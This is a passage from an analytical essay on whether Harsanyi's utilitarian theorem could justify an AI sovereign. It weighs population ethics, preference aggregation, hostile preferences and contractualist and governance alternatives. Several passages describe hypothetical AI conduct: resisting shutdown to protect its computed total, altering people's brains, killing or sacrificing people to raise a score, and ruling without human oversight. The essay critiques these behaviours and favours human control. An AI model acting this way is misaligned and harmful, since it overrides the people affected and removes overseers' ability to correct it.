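Ben has an even chance of 1 or 7 under the first plan and of 1 or 9 under the second, so the second is better for him. Ann's prospects are the same under both. An AI that maximizes the average would still choose the first plan, because under that plan Ben gets his better outcome when nobody else exists to lower the average.

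Gustafsson and colleagues turn this objection into the axiom that one plan is better than another if it improves the prospects of somebody who is sure to exist, worsens nobody's, and doesn't affect anyone whose existence is uncertain. From this and a few other conditions, not including the VNM axioms, they prove that the planner must maximize the expected sum of φ(u) − φ(c) over everyone who exists, where φ is some increasing function. This rules out maximizing the average, but it doesn't determine c, or whether φ gives priority to people who are badly off.

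The value of c matters a great deal for a sovereign. Karnofsky cites an estimate that the future could contain more than 10³⁸ good lives. If c is low enough for those lives to count as gains, and they are about as good as ours, the AI should sacrifice all eight billion people alive today to raise the chance of that future by one in 10²⁸.

### An AI that can change people

In the holiday example, the best available total was 1.25, for Bangkok. Suppose the AI could alter Ben's brain to give him Ann's tastes. Both would then love Cardiff, for a total of 2. An AI that adds up whatever preferences people have at the time has a reason to do this. It would have a stronger reason to make everyone want something easy to provide, or to create new minds that already want it.

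If the sovereign maximized the average utility of whoever was alive at the moment, it could also raise its score by killing people who were less happy than average. Blackorby and colleagues use lifetime utility to avoid such conclusions. On their approach, someone who dies at 30 is still counted, with a shorter and usually worse life.

An AI couldn't avoid the problem by trying not to change people's preferences, because ordinary decisions change them too. Karnofsky gives the example of a five-year-old whose family could stay in their home country or move abroad. Whichever they do, the child may grow into an adult who finds the other option unacceptable. A common suggestion is to treat each person as a different person at each moment, but the AI would still be choosing which of the later people came into existence, and it could choose the ones who were easiest to please.

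Mennen's answer was to count a fixed group, such as the people alive when the AI starts, and to hold their preferences fixed too. This removes the incentive to alter Ben, because Cardiff is still his worst outcome by the preferences he had at the start, however much he would enjoy it after the operation.

The drawback of fixing preferences at launch is that the AI would never learn from anyone's change of mind. If Ben came to hate Amsterdam at 60, the AI would keep sending him there because he loved it at 30. People born after the launch would have no weight of their own, and after about 120 years everyone whose preferences counted would be dead. An AI launched in 1800 would still give slave owners' views the same weight as it did then.

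Pitis's proposal to mix in new weights for later generations would help with this. But if people's future preferences will count, the AI again has a reason to influence them. A designer could reduce that incentive by forbidding certain kinds of influence, such as brain surgery without consent, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help in writing such rules about how the AI may treat people.

### Preferences about other people

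Holding a person's preferences fixed doesn't protect him if other people want him changed. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) imagines a man, Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else would prefer him not to like it. Dave and the others feel equally strongly about this, agree about everything else, and have no views about autonomy. The AI can alter Dave without side effects. An AI that adds up utilities will alter him, because billions of people want the change and only one person doesn't.

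VNM utility doesn't separate Dave's preference about his own life from everyone else's preferences about it. Ann's utility function reflects where she wants to go on holiday, her belief that eating chickens is wrong, and any wish she has to see Ben fail, because all of these affect what she would choose.

Even kind preferences can distort the sum of utilities. If Ann has 50 friends who each gain 0.02 units of utility whenever she gains 1, her interests count twice as much as those of someone without friends.

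Hostile preferences are more dangerous. Suppose 600 people would enjoy seeing Ben harmed. On a scale from 0 for a person's worst outcome to 1 for their best, each of them would gain 0.01, while Ben would fall from 1 to 0. Their total gain of 600 × 0.01 = 6 exceeds Ben's loss of 1, so the AI harms him. None of the 600 needs to feel strongly. To see Ben harmed, each would give up at most a 1% chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst. At that strength, 101 enemies would be enough. If eight billion people wanted Ben harmed, each would need to gain only slightly more than one eight-billionth.

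The 0-to-1 scale makes this worse by limiting Ben's loss to 1, however terrible the harm. But giving him a larger weight would only raise the number of enemies needed to outweigh his loss. Majority rule would protect him even less. If each of the 600 gained only 0.001, their total gain would be 0.6 and the AI would leave Ben alone. A vote would still go against him by 600 to 1.

In the reply that Gardels published, Russell wrote that if somebody's religious belief requires killing you for no other good reason, your right to life wins "every time." He concluded that this puts an upper bound on the weight such beliefs can have. But if the AI adds up everyone's preferences, enough believers can outweigh the victim under any positive bound. If we capped each believer's gain at 0.001, for example, a group of 1,001 believers could still outweigh Ben's loss of 1. To protect him every time, the AI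 must give the belief no weight at all or follow a separate rule against killing him.

### Leaving hostile preferences out

In 1977 Harsanyi proposed excluding all clearly antisocial preferences from the sum, including those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. With this filter, the AI would ignore the 600 people's pleasure, count only Ben's loss, and leave him alone.

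Harsanyi's theorem also applies if we replace each person's preferences with a filtered version that leaves out the hostile part. If the filtered preferences satisfy the VNM axioms and the AI follows them whenever they all agree, the AI must maximize a weighted sum of filtered utilities. It may then overrule what everybody actually wants.

For example, suppose the 600 people could pay to watch Ben humiliated on a stage. Each would gain 0.01 from the show and lose 0.005 by buying a ticket. Ben would hate it, but the money would leave him better off by 0.1 overall. All 601 people want the show to go ahead. An AI that ignores malicious pleasure counts 600 losses of 0.005, which add up to 3, against a gain of only 0.1, so it forbids the show. This violates even weak Pareto as applied to people's actual preferences. Some people will think the AI is right, but its designers can no longer defend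 it by saying that it never overrules a unanimous population, which was Mennen's main argument for using a sum.

If the filter changes each of the 600 utilities by at most 0.01, the total differs from an ordinary sum by at most 6, on a scale that could run from 0 to 601. By Nascimento's result, the AI's violations of the Pareto condition can then be no larger than 12 on that scale. The filtered AI would therefore make the same choice as the unfiltered one in most cases where much is at stake. But a difference of 6 was enough to decide whether it harmed Ben, so a departure from the theorem that is small for the group can still matter greatly to one person.

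Deciding which preferences to filter out is harder. In the discussion under Cederborg's post, a commenter suggested removing preferences for making other people worse off. Cederborg replied that many people who want heretics punished believe that a being with the power to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and they don't want an unethical AI to run the world. These people, Cederborg argued, don't want suffering for its own sake. A filter for malice would miss their preference because it is a moral preference about the AI.

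We could instead exclude every preference about others' lives. This would stop the believers and solve the problem of Ann's 50 friends. But it would also remove parents' wishes for their children and everyone's objections to the enslavement of others. If animals weren't on the list, they would lose their only protection, because they count only through people like Ann who care about them. So designers have to decide who is on the list before they choose a filter.

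### One person against eight billion

Cederborg argues that a single person can also be a danger if the AI gives everyone's utilities the same variance. Suppose Bob has a utility of 1 for one option and 0 for all the others. The standard deviation of his utilities is tiny because nearly all of them are the same, so when the AI divides by it, his favorite option gets an enormous utility.

With N equally likely options, Bob's standard deviation is about 1/√N, so his favorite is worth about √N after we divide by it. Suppose everyone else finds half the options close to their best and half close to their worst. Their standard deviation is 0.5, so each of them can lose at most about 2. If Bob's favorite is the worst outcome for eight billion people, they lose 16 billion in total. Bob's gain exceeds their total loss once N is larger than 16 billion squared, or about 2.6 × 10²⁰.

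An AI sovereign would have far more options than that. Cederborg points out that it could build a successor to itself, and that Bob may care only about which successor it builds. One family of designs would give each person a delegate with anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. Two people's delegates could then have more than 10⁴⁰ combinations of votes. Bob would want exactly one of these designs, though ordinary people would find many of them about equally good.

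Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defended variance normalization by arguing that we should weight options by their probability instead of counting them equally. This helps only if Bob's favorite isn't extremely improbable, since a favorite with probability q counts for about 1/√q. Relative utilitarianism does stop Bob, because it caps his favorite's weight at 1, but it doesn't protect anyone from being outweighed by 600 people with a mild dislike.

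Perhaps nobody has preferences as extreme as Bob's, but in a population of billions, the rule fails if even one person does. Cederborg also assumes that the AI reads everyone's preferences perfectly. If it relied on what people told it, anybody could gain control by claiming to be like Bob.

No one who replied disputed the calculation about Bob. Seth Herd doubted that anyone would build such an AI. He thought developers were more likely to aim for one that follows instructions, and would prefer it to serve their own goals rather than everybody's. Cederborg answered that people might later use an obedient AI to build a sovereign, with little time to examine the sovereign's goal. This is a fair answer, but it makes the argument a warning about one possible future rather than a prediction.

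### Can everyone have a veto?

The condition from the last section, that the AI must leave nobody worse off than they would be without it, might protect individuals. Cederborg argues that no action meets this condition in a population of billions. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of nine heretics, a fanatic and twenty new cakes. Each person gains 1 for every cake they receive, but the fanatic also loses 1 for every cake a heretic receives. If the AI gives the fanatic eleven cakes and each heretic one, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1, so everyone is better off.

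Cederborg replied that some fanatics wouldn't accept cake, or anything else, in exchange for sparing heretics. Suppose a believer thinks that an AI that spares heretics is unethical, and would rather have no AI than an unethical one. If even one heretic would rather have no AI than be punished by it, then whatever the AI does, one of the two would prefer that it didn't exist. The commenter accepted this and proposed comparing each action with what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing. Cederborg thought other believers would object to that too.

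This doesn't contradict Harsanyi's theorem, because the Pareto condition doesn't apply when people disagree. But it means that a guarantee for everybody may be impossible if it covers every preference, including preferences about how the AI treats other people.

Cederborg's own proposal is narrower: each person should have meaningful influence over which preferences the AI adopts about *them*. Dave would have a say about his knuckles, but the believer would have no veto over what happens to heretics. Cederborg claims only that this influence is necessary for an AI to be safe, not that it is sufficient. An AI that simply does what the group wants can't offer it, since the group wants to change Dave.

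If "influence" means the final say, the proposal conflicts with a result that Sen proved in 1970. In Sen's example, two people, here Ann and Ben, have one copy of a scandalous novel. Ann would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than have Ben read it. Ben would most like Ann to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. If each has the final say about their own reading, Ann will not read the book and Ben will. But both would prefer that Ann read it.

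So a planner can't always give two people control over their own lives and also satisfy weak Pareto. The conflict arises because Ann and Ben each care about what the other reads. If the AI ignores those preferences, it lets Ben read the book and overrules both him and Ann, as it did when it forbade the show. If it counts such preferences, it can't promise to leave Dave alone.

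## Does the theorem justify putting an AI in charge?

If the designers have settled whose preferences count, which of those preferences to include, and on what scale to add them, they have a complete ranking of outcomes and lotteries. Harsanyi's theorem is only about that ranking. Someone can accept the ranking and still reject two further claims that the case for an AI sovereign needs: that a decision-maker should choose by calculating the sum, and that the decision-maker should be an AI with the power to impose its choices.

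### A ranking is not a method

Suppose 100 people are ordering dinner from a menu with two dishes. Each gets a utility of 1 from the dish they like better and 0 from the other. If they order for themselves, the total utility is 100. If a planner orders for everyone and guesses each person's taste correctly 90% of the time, the total is about 90. The planner ranks outcomes by total utility, so by its own ranking it should have let people order for themselves.

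Philosophers call the ranking a "criterion of rightness" and the method of choosing a "decision procedure". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* applies this distinction to AI and argues that even developers who accept Harsanyi's sum as an ideal may do better with rules that don't add anything up. In one example, developers ask people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers measures how much people would enjoy the stories, but leaves out what they may think the writers are owed. Everyone might prefer a policy that gives copyright holders a veto once they understood its benefits and drawbacks.

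A defender of Harsanyi can accept all of this and still judge the veto by the sum. But an engineer would then need to know which decision procedures work best in practice before using the theorem to choose one for an AI.

Choosing who should govern is also a choice between lotteries, and the theorem doesn't provide the welfare levels or probabilities needed to make it. Suppose average welfare, on some common scale, is 0.7 under existing governments, 1 under a sovereign that works as intended and 0 under a sovereign with a flawed goal. Even a committed utilitarian should then want the sovereign only if it has more than a 70% chance of working.

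The Pareto condition can even count against the sovereign. If everybody would rather keep human governments, an AI that satisfies weak Pareto must rank its own rule below theirs, and it will step down if it acts on that ranking. With a single dissenter, the condition no longer applies, and the ranking depends on the weights given to each person's utility.

### Could one planner do the calculation?

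*Beyond Preferences* also objects to a single AI that infers everyone's preferences and then optimizes the total. Economists of the Austrian school, such as Friedrich Hayek, argued that no central planner could gather and process the information needed to run an economy. Computer scientists have also shown that for some kinds of planning under uncertainty, no algorithm can always find the best plan, and that for others, the time required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A planner with 300 yes-or-no decisions has about 10⁹⁰ possible plans, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the planner checked every plan, a computer a million times faster would let it handle only about 20 more decisions in the same time.

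A far more capable AI weakens this objection, though speed is not the main reason. The results are about finding the exact best plan in the hardest cases, which existing governments and markets can't do either. A sovereign would only have to do better than they do, and it might if it had good forecasts and good shortcuts.

Maximizing the sum is attractive partly because it never picks an option that is worse for everybody than some alternative. An approximate planner loses that guarantee. But if its total is close to the highest possible, no available alternative can be much better for everyone, as we saw with relative utilitarianism.

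Hayek's point about information is harder to answer. *Beyond Preferences* cites work showing that decentralized decisions, as in competitive markets, can require exponentially less computation than central planning. Shoppers need to know prices and their own tastes, but not anyone else's. An AI could collect much more information than any ministry, but the economy it had to plan would probably contain other AIs, whose behavior might be very hard to predict.

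The defender's best reply is that a utilitarian ruler doesn't have to plan everything. Suppose 100 drivers each choose between a long road, which always gives a utility of 0.5, and a short one. The short road's utility falls steadily from 1 when it is empty to 0.5 when all 100 drivers use it. Left alone, they all take the short road, since it is never worse, and total utility is 50. If half of them took the long road, the other half would get 0.75 each and the total would be 62.5.

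Instead of assigning a road to every driver, the ruler could charge a toll worth 0.25 on the short road and let drivers decide. Half of them would then choose the long road. If the ruler shared out the toll money equally, and money were worth the same to everyone, each driver would end up with 0.625. In real life, money is worth more to the poor, and a toll gives more influence to people who can easily pay it. A ruler who wanted to weight everyone equally might therefore have to redistribute income as well, but it wouldn't have to direct traffic. So the computational objection is much weaker against an AI that sets prices and laws than against one that manages every detail.

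A utilitarian ruler could also grant rights, for example by promising never to harm anyone for other people's enjoyment. If the possibility of such harm would worry each of eight billion people by only a billionth of a unit, the promise is worth 8 units, more than the 6 that Ben's 600 enemies stood to gain from hurting him. But if the AI could harm Ben in secret, nobody would worry, and harming him would raise the total. To protect him reliably, the designers would have to give the AI a rule that it keeps even when breaking it would raise the total, and the AI would then no longer be maximizing that total.

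### Who would build an impartial AI?

According to *Beyond Preferences*, an impartial planner would conflict with the incentives of every developer that could realistically build one. Even a company with a public-spirited mission has to raise money and obey the laws of its home country. The same conflict arises on a small scale with Russell's hypothetical robot, which leaves its owner, Harriet, without dinner to help people in Somalia.

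This objection concerns what is likely, not what would be good, and incentives can change. Rivals who fear losing a race might each prefer an AI that serves all of them to one that serves a competitor. Critch had this kind of bargain between countries in mind. But an AI built by two rival powers could keep the bargain by serving only those two, and neither would have much reason to give weight to the rest of the world.

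If somebody did build the planner, it would put immense power in one place. *Beyond Preferences* predicts "a tyranny of creator values" and cites the history of central planning as a warning. The creators could favor their own values without changing the formula. In the vacant lot example, adding a tire dump to the list of possible outcomes doubled Ann's weight relative to Ben's under the range rule. A developer could make thousands of choices like that, and most people would never notice them.

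*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes similar dangers from AI agents that enforce the law. A company that controlled the agents could have them enforce some laws and ignore others to suit its business, and an authoritarian government could use them to stifle dissent. Perfect enforcement might also make bad laws harder to reform, perhaps because people have often challenged such laws by breaking them.

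A defender can answer that refusing to build a sovereign doesn't spread power around. A company with an army of obedient AIs might be as powerful as a sovereign, and nothing would oblige it to consider anyone else's interests. This is a good reason to prefer an AI that considers everyone's interests over one that serves a dictator, but not to prefer a sovereign over a world in which nobody has that much power, if such a world is still possible.

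### Agreements instead of a sum

*Beyond Preferences* proposes that people negotiate standards for each kind of AI and that each AI follow the standards for its role. A self-driving car would obey the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. The paper calls this contractualist alignment, after the tradition in moral philosophy that bases principles on fair agreement.

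It claims mainly practical advantages. Developers don't have to be unusually benevolent, because self-interested parties can all gain from an agreement. An AI also needs less information to follow a limited set of rules than to estimate the preferences of billions of people. And the public can debate rules more easily than weights. For example, people can agree that cars should stop at red lights without agreeing on the value of a human life.

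Others have since developed the idea. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AIs with limited time and computing power approximate what a fair negotiation would produce. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI negotiators could consider both what each party gains from a deal and whether the deal is justifiable to them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would bind AI agents with legal contracts, so that nobody has to rely on an agent's goodwill. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects more strongly to a single AI for everyone, arguing that no system can be fairly aligned with several parties at once. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't refute this claim, since it doesn't show that any particular weights are fair.

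People may not agree on the rules an AI should follow. *Beyond Preferences* argues that the AI could follow the rules they would agree to if they negotiated, and that people can use different rules where one person's AI barely affects anyone else. The paper acknowledges that disagreement is more dangerous when an AI could seriously harm outsiders, but suggests that people might at least agree on minimal safety standards. It adds that using a weighted sum of everyone's preferences also requires people to agree on how to compare and weigh them, which would be harder than agreeing on rules.

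This last point seems right. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker, because Harsanyi's impartial observer was also meant to show what people would choose under fair conditions, and he again arrived at a sum of utilities. Rawls described the conditions differently and got a different answer. A contractualist who relies on hypothetical agreement must specify what the imaginary negotiators know and how they treat risk, which will reopen many of the disputes about the sum.

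Real agreements have a different weakness, because they depend on what each side could do if they didn't agree. Ann, for example, could threaten to turn the lot into a tire dump. Chickens and people who haven't been born can't negotiate at all. *Beyond Preferences* suggests that the parties should start from a fair bargaining position, or that the standards should be ones nobody could reasonably reject, but doesn't choose between them. A weighted sum at least counts everyone on the list, including those with nothing to bargain with.

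People who make separate agreements can also miss useful trades, as Ann and Ben did when they settled their holiday disputes by separate coin tosses. Many AIs that each followed a fair rule in their own area could miss trades in the same way. Avoiding a single ruler may be worth that loss, but Harsanyi's conditions rule out losses of this kind.

### Can the losers complain?

Suppose an AI sovereign adds up everyone's utilities correctly and then floods Ben's valley to supply a city with water. Ben asks why he should accept this. The AI can't appeal to unanimity, because Ben objects. It can't appeal to consistency either, because a planner that gave more weight to Ben and his neighbors would have been just as consistent, would have respected unanimity just as well, and might have spared the valley.

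Even if Ben accepted a separate defense of the designers' weights, he could still complain that nobody gave the AI the authority to flood his home. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that knowing best gives someone the right to rule. A doctor may know that an operation would be good for Ben, but still needs his permission.

Democratic governments can also flood a valley without every resident's consent, but Ben can usually demand an explanation, appeal to a court and vote against the people responsible. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary when a system can't give reasons that people understand. It calls this "governance by no one" when there is also no identifiable author and no real chance of having a decision reconsidered.

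Ben's complaint was that his right to object shouldn't depend on how many people want the water. A utilitarian could include his resentment in the sum as a harm, but enough gains to other people could still outweigh it.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) sets out six conditions for giving an AI a role in government and rejects any proposal that fails even one. Rost applies them to a superintelligent AI with a much more limited role than a sovereign's, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the AI and must periodically renew its authority, and it at least tries to do what they have asked.

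| Condition | What it requires | Rost's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | The AI answers to a body that can impose penalties | Depends mainly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct the AI or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, but open to dispute |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what the AI does | Fails, and needs new political theory |
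| Subsidiarity | The AI acts only where lower levels of government can't | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government keeps working if the AI fails | Fails, but better institutions might help |

On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes an AI whose reasoning is hidden from one whose reasoning no human could follow even with full access to it. Better tools for inspecting AI systems might solve the first problem but not the second.

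The condition of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. A utilitarian ruler that granted rights but could withdraw them whenever that would increase total welfare would violate this condition, however well it behaved.

Subsidiarity would be hard to maintain because the AI would be better than humans at nearly everything. Each proposal to extend its mandate could look sensible, and legislatures might approve one after another until they had little left to decide.

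Rost also argues that an AI could weaken several safeguards at once. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question and replace its leaders. If an AI far surpassed its overseers, they might be unable to understand its reasons, judge its answers or enforce penalties.

Rost considers good results the best argument for AI rule. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, citizens don't need to understand the AI's reasoning if they can judge its record. But if the AI changed the world enough, it would be very hard to tell what would have happened without it. The AI could also influence the measures people used to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those measures were any good.

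A sovereign based on Harsanyi's theorem would be measured by total utility. If the AI announced that this total had risen by 10%, Ben couldn't check the claim without a common scale for people's utilities, and someone has to choose that scale.

Rost anticipates the objection that conditions taken from democratic theory are bound to rule out an AI that people can't understand, and replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass the test of accountability, for example, while a secret algorithm that some Wisconsin judges consult in sentencing partly fails the test of legitimacy. This answers only part of the objection. Rost calls the gap between an AI and its overseers "radical" once they can no longer judge the AI well enough to keep the safeguards working, so unsurprisingly the safeguards fail beyond that point. We don't know whether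 a real AI would reach that point, or whether people could use other AIs to help them judge it. Rost accepts that several AIs checking one another would change the analysis.

### What developers say they want

Published rules for AI models now strongly emphasize human control. In September 2026 Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct that it intends to use in developing its own models from 2027 onward (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The code would require a model never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways that humans can understand, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). The company had already promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability (Albergotti, *Microsoft superintelligence team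 promises to keep humans in charge*, 2025). Microsoft AI describes its goal as AI "within limits", which tends to specialize in particular areas, and rejects something close to a sovereign, "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy."

An AI that only maximized the sum would have a reason to resist shutdown whenever it expected shutdown to lower the sum. Microsoft's rule would forbid this even if the AI were right. The rule will sometimes lead to a worse outcome, but it lets people correct an AI that has the wrong weights or has misunderstood what they want.

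The draft also takes a position on whose interests count. It says Microsoft's AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or have rights. BNN Bloomberg contrasts this with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes the company as "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could have moral status. If both companies built an AI that added up utilities, they might disagree about whether to include the AI's own utility.

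Keeping humans in control doesn't settle how to treat people who disagree. If Ann tells the AI to flood the valley and Ben tells it to stop, someone must already have decided whose instructions it follows.
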